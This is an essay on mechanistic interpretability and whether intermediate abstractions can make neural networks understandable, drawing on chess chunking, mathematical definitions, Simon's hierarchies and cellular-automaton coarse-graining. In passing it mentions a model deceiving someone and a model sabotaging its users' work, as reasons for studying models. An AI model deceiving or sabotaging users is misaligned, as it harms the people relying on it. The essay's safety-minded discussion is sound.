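# Can Intermediate Abstractions Make Neural Networks Understandable to People?

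## What would it mean to understand a system too large to trace?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a very long series of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers write the rules for arranging and training it, but an automatic procedure sets the numbers that determine its behaviour, adjusting them over many examples. The best-known networks today are large language models, which produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers can read every number inside such a model and still not know how it arrives at an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers place much of their hope in intermediate abstractions, which are concepts or mathematical descriptions at a level between the network's smallest parts and its overall behaviour. These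 let a person reason about the network without following every part.

A short calculation shows why people need them. A language model produces text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of a word. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, an estimate from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, counts about two arithmetic operations per token for every active parameter. A parameter is one of the numbers that training fixes, and an active one takes part in producing the token at hand. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, that makes

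2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10^11 operations per token.

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. A person who did one operation a second, without sleep or error, would need about 6,300 years to follow a single token. A reply of 500 tokens, about a page of text, takes 10^14 operations, which would take the same person a little over three million years.

The 100 billion figure is a deliberately high guess for GPT-4o, a 2024 model whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois (2026) put the newest high-end models at about a trillion parameters, though many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. A later overview by Epoch AI still gives "100 trillion-odd calculations" per response. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and there would still be too many calculations for a person to do with a pencil.

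Someone who finished the trace anyway would have 200 billion true statements of the form "this number times that number makes this", but would not know why the model produced "Paris" and not "Lyon". In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) described the same situation for networks that classify images. Fewer than 100 lines of code define such a network, and engineers can compute any value inside it, yet nobody the two knew felt able to say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes knowledge from understanding in a similar way. A person can know that it is raining while knowing almost nothing else about rain, whereas what a person understands is structured and interconnected.

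### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this idea on a machine whose workings are already understood, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. An earlier team had reconstructed the complete wiring of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used a simulator to record the state of every wire while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

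One method was to remove transistors one at a time. For 1,565 of them the removal made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, because those transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that one game needed and another did not. A careless analyst might wrongly conclude that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. The resulting picture was badly misleading even though the data were complete and the experiments were properly causal.

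Undergraduates nevertheless learn how this kind of chip works. A few transistors make a logic gate, a few gates make a circuit that adds two binary digits, and several of those circuits make an adder for whole bytes, which works on numbers stored in registers that hold one number each. A student who knows what an adder does can ignore the transistors inside it. Gates, adders and registers are intermediate abstractions, and the methods from neuroscience did not recover the hierarchy they form. Unlike the chip, which people designed out of adders and registers, a trained network has an inside that nobody designed, so there is no guarantee that it contains parts this tidy.

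### The parts of a neural network

The smallest working part of a network is a unit, or neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the sum after a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. For example, if the weights are 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, so the unit passes on 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so it passes on 0.

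The weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine what the network computes. They make up nearly all of the parameters and stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network produces internally while processing one input, such as the 2 and the 0 above. Designers stack units in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as input. In a language model, the first step turns every token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates every token's list, using the lists of the preceding tokens as well, and the last layer produces a score for every possible next token.

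None of that explains what any activation represents. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to a compiled program, which a processor can run but a person can hardly read, and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. A reverse engineer can't understand the instruction y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, and must first work out which part of memory holds x. In a network, the counterpart of a variable is a feature, a pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input or of the computation. The pattern is often a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of activations, such as a lot of unit 12, a little of unit 40 and minus some of unit 7.

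Neural networks would be easier to understand if every feature were a single neuron. Some features are, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah also admits that a satisfying definition of "feature" is surprisingly hard to give. A car detector seems to be a real unit of the computation and a car-and-cat detector an arbitrary mixture, yet both qualify if any function of the input counts as a feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) adds that researchers use the word both for the pattern inside the model and for the property outside it, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The first sense is the one that matters for explaining a computation.

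A circuit is a part of a network, including its connections, that researchers claim carries out one identifiable piece of computation. For example, when a model must choose between "is" and "are", some activations might locate the subject of the sentence, others might record whether it is singular or plural, and a later part might use that record to raise the score of the right verb. If so, the record would be a feature, and the parts that write and read it would form a circuit.

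### Marr's three levels

The hypothesis about verbs describes the model at a level between its individual multiplications and its correct grammar. The usual account of such levels comes from David Marr, who moved from neuroscience to an AI laboratory to study vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) recalls the excitement over recordings from single brain cells, some of which responded to the sight of a hand, and his later disappointment that finding a hand detector didn't show anyone how to program one. He concluded that the field was describing cells without explaining what they accomplished, and that it had not asked at which level the explanation should lie. An earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), had four levels, but later researchers mostly use three.

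He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate them with a supermarket cash register.

- Goal (Marr's "computational" level): what the machine computes, and why. The register adds prices.
- Algorithm: how it represents the numbers and by which steps it transforms them. To add 89 and 12 in decimal digits, add 9 and 2, write 1, carry 1, then add 8, 1 and the carried 1, which gives 101. A register that works in binary turns 1011001 and 0001100 into 1100101, by the same kind of carrying on different symbols.
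- Implementation: what physically does it. Toothed wheels will serve, and so will silicon.

The levels constrain but do not determine one another. In *Vision* (1982), Marr held that the goal is fairly independent of the algorithm and hardware, since the task alone determines it, while the algorithm depends on both the goal and the hardware that runs it.

People understand neural networks much better at some of the three levels than at others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify the implementation with the multiplications by the weights and the chips that perform them, and observe that people know essentially everything about it. The overall goal of a language model in training, to predict the next token, is also public. Ayonrinde and colleagues complain, with some justification, that researchers have neglected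 the goals of more specific behaviours, such as what would count as success when a model deceives someone. People know least about the algorithm, which an account of features and circuits would describe.

### Four things that "understanding" can mean

Whether an account at that level would count as understanding depends on what one means by the word. People use it for at least four achievements, and abstractions help with some more than others.

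- Predicting behaviour: saying what the system will do without running it.
- Knowing what an intervention will do, an intervention being a deliberate change to an internal value, made in order to observe what happens to the output.
- Answering any particular question about the system, given time.
- Holding the whole system in mind at once.

People can often predict what a system will do without knowing how it works inside. Someone who has played Donkey Kong for years can predict the chip's behaviour very well and may never have heard of a processor register. But past behaviour is a poor guide to how a system will handle unfamiliar inputs. A shopper who knows the cash register's carrying rule can predict totals that no customer has ever reached, and one who also knows that the display has six digits can predict where the machine will fail.

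An explanation, unlike a list of results, helps people predict the effects of interventions nobody has tried. Jonas and Kording's record of 3,510 single-transistor removals is a kind of knowledge about interventions, but it doesn't show what would happen in a fourth game, or after any of the roughly six million possible removals of two transistors together. Someone who knows which transistors form the adder can make a good guess at both. Williams and colleagues say a key virtue of mechanistic explanations is that they reveal how one might change or control the thing explained.

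People who maintain large software normally answer questions about it on demand. Olah points out that a compiled operating system is also enormous, and that reverse engineers often do come to understand one eventually. No single engineer knows all of it, so they find and read the part relevant to each question. This method works only if the parts make sense separately, which is why Olah considers finding such parts in the activations essential to the whole effort. A person tracing the network with a pencil could also answer questions, but would need 6,300 years per token, while an abstraction makes it possible to answer within a working week.

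A person can hold all of a small system in mind. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but Lillicrap and Kording show that a player who follows three rules will never lose. A language model can't be reduced to a few rules in this way, because so much of its content consists of particular facts. They give the example of balloons, which come in rubber or foil and which children and clowns tend to carry. These facts don't follow from a general principle, so an abstraction can't replace them. A person might one day be able to hold in mind how a model stores and retrieves facts, but not all the facts it stores.

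So abstractions could in principle let people predict and control a model and get answers on demand, wherever the abstractions apply, but they would give only an outline of the whole system. That seems acceptable for most purposes, since nobody holds an entire operating system in mind either. The limit is more serious when the question is about the whole system, such as whether anything in a model would lead it to sabotage its users' work. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that safety calls for knowledge of how a trained system is organised overall, which explanations of separate parts do not supply.

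A harder test of whether people understand a system is whether they can build it themselves. Marr thought that anyone who knew how a brain detects hands should be able to program a hand detector. Lillicrap and Kording would accept an "intermediate language" for networks if it let engineers write a good image classifier directly, without training a network. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that researchers understood some chunks of networks well enough to write the weights by hand. Passing this test for one chunk is strong evidence of understanding that chunk, but little evidence about the rest of the network.

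### Understanding as compression

The rules of tic-tac-toe and the notion of an adder are both short, and both let a person recover a great deal that they leave out. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld built a general theory on this. According to Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and more minimal description. He measures the length of a description by a standard formula from statistics:

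total length = length of the general rule + length of the data, given the rule.

A string of a million alternating zeros and ones takes a million symbols to write out, but the rule "alternate, starting with 0, a million times" describes it completely. No rule shortens a random string of the same length, so describing it still takes about a million symbols.

Wilkenfeld's best case is a fellow student who, to save time in an exam, memorised an entire proof about a system of logic. If he had forgotten one line in the middle, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. A trained logician remembers only the rules of the system and the fact that the proof goes by induction (show that a claim holds for the simplest case, then that it carries over from each case to the next), and she rebuilds the rest from those. The theory fits answering questions on demand especially well, since she can work out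 answers from the little she remembers. Wilkenfeld also discusses rival theories, one of which requires a grasp of how changes in one variable show up in another, and another the ability to use a theory to make predictions. He thinks a person with a good compression will usually have such abilities anyway.

The standard objection to the compression view is that a zip program makes a file smaller, by replacing repeated strings with short references, without making it any easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise this objection themselves, though they otherwise favour the view. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that engineers could shrink neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from millions of parameters to about 100,000, but that the small versions were not intelligible to people in any meaningful sense. Wilkenfeld himself discusses an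 example from logic. A single connective, the Sheffer stroke, can replace "and", "or", "not" and "if", but hardly anyone can think in the very economical system that results.

He concedes that not every compression helps. He replies that understanding is a state of persons, so a compression counts only if a person could reconstruct the information from it. Someone with a zip file has to unpack it before answering anything, and then faces the original again, whereas the student can reason with the adder directly.

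The reply succeeds, but it means that whether a description explains anything depends on the reader's abilities as well as on the description's length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count as explanations those compressions "that facilitate the understanding of phenomena", which would be circular as a definition of understanding. Wilkenfeld's version at least suggests a test, which is to give someone the short description and see how much they can work out from it unaided. For a network, the description must also be faithful, meaning that it describes what the network computes and doesn't just reproduce its outputs. It remains a conjecture that the algorithms inside capable networks have faithful descriptions people can use. What a person can use also depends on the concepts they already have. The logician's note is short because she knows what induction is. Without that concept, she would have to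 memorise the proof line by line, as the student did.

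## How do concepts and definitions bring a long chain of steps within human reach?

The student who memorised the proof had to keep every line in memory, while the logician had to keep only a few items. People can hold only a handful of items in mind at once, but a single item can be large. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed early measurements of this limit. After hearing a list once, people can repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones), or about five one-syllable English words drawn from a set of a thousand. A binary digit carries one bit of information, enough to answer one yes-or-no question, and a word from that set carries about ten, so people retain about 9 bits from the list of digits and about 50 from the list of words. Miller concluded that immediate memory is limited by the number of chunks, which are familiar units that a person treats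 as one thing, and hardly at all by how much information each chunk contains.

People can therefore remember more by building bigger chunks, which Miller called recoding. He described a demonstration by Sidney Smith. The 18 binary digits 101000100111001110 are far more than any of Smith's subjects could repeat after one presentation. Someone who splits them into threes and names each possible triple with a digit from 0 to 7 only has to remember 504716. Smith taught schemes like this to 20 people, who studied them for five or ten minutes. Their spans grew, but less than he had expected, apparently because they lost part of the next group while still naming the last one. Smith then drilled himself for much longer and could repeat about 40 binary digits without error.

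Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) treats Miller's figure of seven as a rough estimate and puts the real capacity at three to five chunks. If so, people depend even more on large chunks.

### What chess masters remember

Smith invented his groups, whereas chess players learn theirs from the game. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but better ones. He also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

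In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a position from a real game, with about 25 pieces, and then tried to set it up on an empty board. The master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. On a second set of positions, none taken from the middle of an exchange, the master placed 81 per cent of the pieces correctly, the amateur 49 per cent and the beginner 33 per cent. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage.

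To find the chunks, Chase and Simon filmed the players and timed the gaps between placements. The players set pieces down in quick bursts separated by pauses of more than two seconds. Within a burst, successive pieces tended to defend each other, stand side by side or share a colour. Pieces on either side of a pause were related in these ways about as often as chance would predict. The master's first burst averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three stock types: chains of pawns, castled kings with the pieces around them, and clusters of one colour.

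The master also recalled more chunks than the beginner, 7.7 against 5.3. Chase and Simon had not expected this, and it doesn't fit a limit of three to five chunks either. They suggested that he might organise his chunks into larger groups, or fill in gaps from his general knowledge of chess. Later experiments point towards larger groups, because players usually put back no more than three chunks, and masters who saw the positions on a computer screen had chunks of up to 15 pieces.

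Experts keep some of their advantage in recall even when the material is random. Textbooks long repeated that they lose all of it, but an experiment with three players could easily miss a small effect. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments and found the strongest group ahead on random boards in all but the 1973 study. A difference of 400 points on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength, meant recalling about one extra piece on a random board and about five on a real one. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found experts ahead in 49 of 55 experiments, in fields that included music and programming. The correlation between expertise and recall of random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction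 for unpublished weak results.

The most likely explanation is that a few familiar patterns turn up by chance even on a random board, and masters know more patterns. This supports the chunking account, since a random board has no overall structure for a master to grasp. Remembering a position is not the same as understanding it, but the experiments suggest that a vocabulary helps only as far as the material contains the patterns it names. Likewise, human concepts must help people understand the inside of a neural network only as far as the network contains the patterns those concepts describe.

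### Naming intermediate results

Chunks help with reasoning as well as memory, because a person can name the result of several steps and then use the name in a single step. Suppose someone wants to raise a number x to the power 1,048,576. Multiplying x by itself over and over takes 1,048,575 multiplications. The alternative is to square x, name the result, square that, and continue:

a₁ = x × x
a₂ = a₁ × a₁
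…
a₂₀ = a₁₉ × a₁₉

Each line doubles the exponent, so a₂₀ is x to the power of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Computing it this way takes twenty multiplications instead of more than a million. A reader can also check any line without working out what the name in it stands for in terms of x.

Number notation works in a similar way. Recording 999,999 as a tally takes 999,999 strokes. With extra symbols for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, it takes only 54 symbols, nine of each kind including the stroke. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) take this as the model for mathematical definitions. They prove that, with symbols for the powers of ten, a person who writes up to nine more symbols can cover a range of numbers about ten times as large.

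They then looked for similar savings in Mathlib, a library of roughly 500,000 definitions and theorems in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. They compared each entry's length as written with its length after every name is repeatedly replaced by its definition until only primitive symbols are left. A typical entry has about 50 to 120 tokens as written, however many layers of definitions lie beneath it. The expanded length roughly doubles with each layer, and there are up to about 300 layers. The entry stating that zero is infinitesimal has eight tokens and expands to 3.6 × 10³¹ symbols. The longest expansion, of a theorem in algebraic geometry, has about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

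These figures overstate how much a learner is spared, because they count a definition again each time something refers to it, and a learner needs to read it only once. The steady length of the entries also partly reflects the habits of the people who write them, who tend to split up anything that gets too long. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) counts only the layers of definitions that the checker may have to unfold one inside another. Powers, for example, rest on multiplication, which rests on addition, making three layers. The median is seven layers and the maximum is 60, and the ten deepest definitions all belong to measure theory, the theory behind integration and probability. The savings are also uneven. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), a self-contained stock of reusable lemmas seems harder to achieve in analysis than in algebra.

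Names don't help with everything, just as no rule shortens a random string of digits. Aksenov and colleagues prove this for strings of symbols in which order matters. Even a fairly generous supply of names for pieces of strings can't shorten all the strings by more than a constant factor, because there are far more long strings than short descriptions. Since the savings in Mathlib are enormous, they infer that the mathematics people discover and value is a small, unusually compressible part of all valid deductions. If they are right, people have been working where good definitions exist, and the success of definitions in mathematics is weak evidence that a trained network will have good definitions too.

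### Lemmas and the length of proofs

In a proof, the counterpart of a named result is a lemma, a statement proved once and then used as often as needed. Suppose the only rules are that 1 is a number, and that if x is a number then so is x + 1. Proving that 1,048,577 is a number then takes 1,048,576 applications of the second rule. But applying that rule twice proves the lemma that if x is a number, so is x + 2. Applying this lemma twice proves a second lemma, for x + 4. If each new lemma doubles the increment in this way, the twentieth covers x + 1,048,576, and applying it once to 1 finishes the proof. Each lemma takes two steps to prove, just as each squaring took one multiplication.

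Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that a mechanical procedure can remove every lemma from a proof in first-order logic, the standard logic for statements about individual objects. But the procedure has to repeat a lemma's own proof everywhere the lemma was used, which can make the full proof much longer.

In "A Curious Inference" (1987), the logician George Boolos constructed a small problem for which the long version is physically impossible to write. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, set out its five premises. In everyday notation, three of them define a function f:

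f(x, 1) = 2
f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))

The other two premises are that 1 has a property d, and that if x has d, so does x + 1. The task is to prove that f(5, 5) has d.

The function grows extremely fast. f(1, y) is 2y, and f(2, y) is 2 to the power y. f(3, y) is a tower of y twos, each the exponent of the one below, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. The obvious proof starts at 1 and applies the last premise until it reaches f(5, 5), which takes more steps than there are atoms in the universe. Boolos showed that any first-order proof without lemmas needs a number of steps comparable to f(5, 5). Lemmas of the kind above, which stay within first-order logic, don't make the proof short enough to write out. *Boolos Curious Inference*, a computer-checked treatment of the problem, describes even the shortest derivation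 in a standard first-order system as astronomically huge.

The short proof uses second-order logic, in which one can also make statements about sets and properties of objects. It runs as follows.

1. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. Let N be the collection of everything that belongs to all inductive sets. N is itself inductive.
2. Call x good if f(x, y) is in N for every y in N.
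3. The number 1 is good. This is because f(1, 1) is 2, which is in N, and each further value f(1, y + 1) is just 2 more than the one before.
4. If x is good, so is x + 1. The first value, f(x + 1, 1), is 2. If f(x + 1, y) is in N, then the next value is f(x, f(x + 1, y)), which is in N because x is good.
5. So the good numbers form an inductive set, and everything in N is good, including 5. Therefore f(5, 5) is in N. The things with property d also form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) has d.

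The formal argument takes a page or two, or fourteen lemmas in the computer-checked version. It doesn't require calculating f(5, 5). In *A Lost Proof*, Benzmüller and Kerber describe the impossibly long version as the result of carrying out an argument at too low a level. Boolos concluded that, because people see fairly easily that f(5, 5) must have the property, a standard first-order system can't be a good model of how they recognise that one thing follows from another.

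Finding the right concepts is a separate problem. When Benzmüller and colleagues gave Boolos's problem to automatic theorem provers, the programs could not solve it unaided. The team then supplied two definitions, one of an inductive set and one of the property that f(x, y) lies in N. To their surprise, several provers found the necessary lemmas and a short proof by themselves. In their 2022 paper, the team expected full automation to come within reach, but in *Automation of Boolos’ Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2025), a person still proposed one or two definitions first.

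Like Boolos's impossibly long proof, a trace of every multiplication in a language model is complete and correct but too low-level to follow. His example shows how many steps a richer concept can save, but it isn't evidence that a suitable concept exists for any particular network, because he built his problem around one.

### Proofs that people have checked but not condensed

Concepts and definitions have not yet brought some long arguments within human reach. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour, and considered the smallest such map. Then they listed small arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. But a map that contains any of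 these arrangements can't be the smallest that needs a fifth colour, because one can turn a four-colouring of a smaller map into a four-colouring of it. So no map needs a fifth colour.

That outline is easy to follow, and it reduces infinitely many maps to a finite list. But the list is very long, and the computer had to check it case by case. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the whole proof that a proof assistant could verify. This removed most of the remaining doubt about the proof's correctness, but did not make the cases easier to survey.

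The geometer William Thurston discussed the reaction to Appel and Haken's proof in the essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). In his view, mathematicians already knew the theorem was true but wanted to understand why, and the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem or its proof. He thought the profession's aim was to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that producing theorems was only part of this.

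Machine-found proofs raise the same problem, and formal verification does not solve it. A checker such as Lean can confirm that every step follows from earlier ones, but a correct proof need not explain anything to a reader. A shorter proof does not always explain more, either. Aksenov and colleagues point out that a single command in Mathlib can stand for a long series of routine references, which Lean fills in automatically. A proof that consists mainly of such commands is short because it leaves those references for the computer to fill in.

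People have nevertheless turned some machine-found proofs into readable ones. E, one of the provers that solved Boolos's problem, produced a long series of formal clauses. Benzmüller and colleagues rewrote these as an informal four-part argument, whose first three parts establish the lemmas, and found the result quite intuitive. In 2026, language models also helped Aksenov and colleagues prove their theorems about notation, and an automated system called Aleph verified theorems from the paper in Lean. The paper presents the proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The one about powers of ten fits on a page and uses little more than the count of nines given above.

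In both cases the people who vouch for the readable version also produced it, so their judgement is weaker evidence than that of outsiders would be. The proofs are also short and use concepts that mathematicians already had. They are good evidence that a machine's involvement doesn't by itself put a proof beyond human understanding, but they are little evidence of whether people could understand a proof as long as the four-colour case analysis, or one built on entirely new concepts.

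### The cost of a vocabulary

A concept saves steps only for someone who has learned it. The longest of Smith's schemes had only 32 names, yet people could not learn to use it well in a few minutes. Gobet and Simon cite an estimate that high expertise in chess takes 10,000 hours of practice and study, or about ten years. The eight-token entry about zero is quick to follow for a reader who knows the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes infinitely small ones, but any other reader has to start several layers of definitions further down.

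A larger vocabulary allows shorter descriptions but takes longer to learn. A person who knows symbols only for the six powers of ten from 1 to 100,000 may need up to 54 symbols to write a number below a million. Lagrange proved that every whole number is the sum of at most four squares, so a person with a symbol for each square would never need more than four, but would have to learn 999 different symbols to cover the same numbers. Aksenov and colleagues argue that mathematicians choose definitions under a similar constraint, because they need enough landmarks to find their way but have limited memory for new ones. A description of a neural network that used a hundred thousand named features could be brief for each input and still be of little use to a person.

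Layers of definitions also depend on one another in ways that are easy to overlook. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* notes that a change to the definition of addition can break a result about powers, even one that never mentions addition. Similarly, if an explanation of a network rests on several layers of features, a mistake about a feature near the bottom could invalidate everything above it.

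A concept is most worth learning when it is useful in many places. Physicists and engineers have used Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into waves, for two centuries, so researchers already knew it when it turned out to explain the calculations of a small trained network. When a machine's concepts are new to everyone, people have to learn them from the machine, as chess grandmasters have tried to do with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game.

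## When does a complex system have good intermediate abstractions?

Whether people can understand a system depends on its structure as well as on the concepts they know. Herbert Simon, who later ran the chess experiments with Chase, observed in *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) that complex systems of very different kinds tend to consist of parts within parts. Cells make up tissues, and tissues make up organs. Families make up villages, and words make up phrases and sentences. He told a story about two watchmakers to explain why this arrangement is so common.

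### The two watchmakers

Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers often phone them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora assembles stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When a call interrupts him, he loses only his work on the current unit.

Suppose that each time either man adds a part, there is one chance in a hundred that the telephone rings. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row undisturbed. The probability of that is

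0.99^1000 ≈ 0.000043,

or about one attempt in 23,000. An interrupted attempt costs him about 100 parts on average, so he places some 2.3 million parts for every watch he completes. Hora has to complete 100 small units, 10 larger ones and the watch itself, which makes 111 assemblies of ten pieces each. He gets through one of these undisturbed with probability 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90, and needs only about 1,170 placements per watch.

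Tempus therefore works about 2,000 times as long as Hora. Simon's figure is 4,000 because, in his quick estimate, he counted five pieces for each of Hora's attempts, although most of them run to the full ten. He didn't want anyone to take the number seriously. He concluded from the story that complex things arise much faster when stable intermediate forms exist, so hierarchies are the complex forms that "have the time to evolve".

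### Near-decomposability

Parts within parts make a system easier to understand only if the parts don't interact too strongly. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 16 and 24 degrees, and a similar room has two at 26 and 34. Within hours, the first room settles near 20 degrees and the second near 30. Over the following days, both drift towards 25. One thermometer per room is enough to predict this slow drift, because by then the cubicles in each room are at nearly the same temperature.

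To make this precise, let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. If one writes all these rates in a square table and groups the cubicles by room, the large numbers fall into blocks along the diagonal. Every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small ε. Simon calls a system with such a table nearly decomposable, and states two properties that follow:

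- over short periods, each part behaves almost independently of the others;
- over long periods, each part depends on the others only through aggregates, such as the average temperature of a room.

Few possible tables look like this, but Simon thought the tables for many natural systems do. He suspected that complex systems without such a structure would largely "escape our observation and our understanding", since analysing them would take more memory and calculation than people can manage. He saw that hierarchies may therefore seem common partly because they are the systems people notice, but he thought the watchmaker argument was at least half of the explanation.

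### What a gas leaves out

In a gas, a few aggregates can replace an enormous amount of detail. About 10^23 molecules of air fill four litres at room temperature and normal pressure. A complete description needs six numbers for every molecule, three for its position and three for its velocity. An engineer normally uses three numbers for the whole gas, its pressure P, volume V and temperature T, which obey

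PV = NkT,

where N is the number of molecules and k is a constant. If a piston halves the volume and the temperature stays the same, the pressure doubles, because the molecules now hit each patch of wall twice as often.

The missing detail doesn't matter because pressure is the sum of a vast number of tiny impacts. When N independent contributions vary at random, their total typically varies by about 1/√N of its size. For 10^23 molecules, that is about three parts in a trillion, far too little for a pressure gauge to register.

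The same detail matters a great deal for other questions. *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of a single molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, so pressure and temperature don't help predict where a particular molecule will be a second later. The formula also assumes that the gas has reached equilibrium and that its molecules barely attract one another. Simon treats a rarefied gas as the limiting case in which the parts are practically independent, and the approximation gets worse as the gas becomes denser.

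### The condition for a good coarse-graining

Replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables is called coarse-graining. Let x be a detailed state of the system, F the rule that advances it by a fixed amount of time, S a way of summarising it, and G a rule that advances the summary. The coarse-graining is exact if

S(F(x)) = G(S(x)) for every x.

In words, advancing the system and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising the system and then advancing the summary. Mathematicians say the two operations commute. If the condition holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps, so a person who wants only the summary can ignore the detailed system and use G alone.

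You can test a summary by looking for two detailed states that it describes the same way. If their summaries later differ, no rule G can work, because G would have to produce two different results from the same summary. A summary that describes every state as "something" passes this test but is useless. A good summary must also keep information that people want, and its rule must be easier to use than the original.

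Each layer of a neural network can be treated as a time step. A good abstraction would then summarize the activations at one layer in a way that lets a person work out the matching summary at the next. Causal abstraction, a test for explanations of networks, extends the same condition to interventions.

### A cellular automaton by hand

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied this condition in cellular automata, which are simple enough to check completely. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule sets the middle cell's new colour for each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

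Under rule 146, a cell becomes black if the three-cell pattern centred on it is 111, 100 or 001, where 1 is black, and white otherwise. The result looks random. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004) summarizes the row by dividing it into blocks of three cells and calling a block black only if all three cells are black. One step of the coarse rule, which acts on blocks, corresponds to three steps of rule 146.

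One can find the coarse rule by hand. Suppose three neighbouring cells are all black after one step. Before the step, the three overlapping patterns centred on them must each have been 111, 100 or 001. None of these can follow 001, because the next pattern to the right would begin with 01. Only 001 can follow 100, so that sequence ends after two patterns. So all three patterns must have been 111, and three black cells in a row can only come from five in a row. For the same reason, five can only come from seven, and seven from nine.

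A block is therefore completely black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were completely black at the start. This is another elementary rule, number 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black before. Here is an example, with dots for cells whose colour depends on neighbours outside the row:

| Detailed steps | Cells under rule 146 | Summary |
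|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 111 111 110 010 | 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 1 | ·11 111 111 101 10· | |
| 2 | ··1 111 111 000 0·· | |
| 3 | ··· 111 110 100 ··· | · 1 0 0 · |

Applying rule 128 once to 1 1 1 0 0 also gives 1 0 0 in the middle.

The coarse rule allows a shortcut because black regions shrink from both ends. A run of 2,001 black cells will be 1,001 cells long after 500 steps, and we can work this out without calculating the steps in between. However, the random-looking behaviour of rule 146 occurs in patterns that appear as white in the summary, so the summary gives no further information once the long black runs have gone.

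A more natural-looking summary, in which a block counts as black when most of its cells are black, fails. The rows 111 111 111 and 110 111 111 then have the same summary, but after three steps the middle block is 111 in one case and 000 in the other. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to try the possibilities to find a summary that works.

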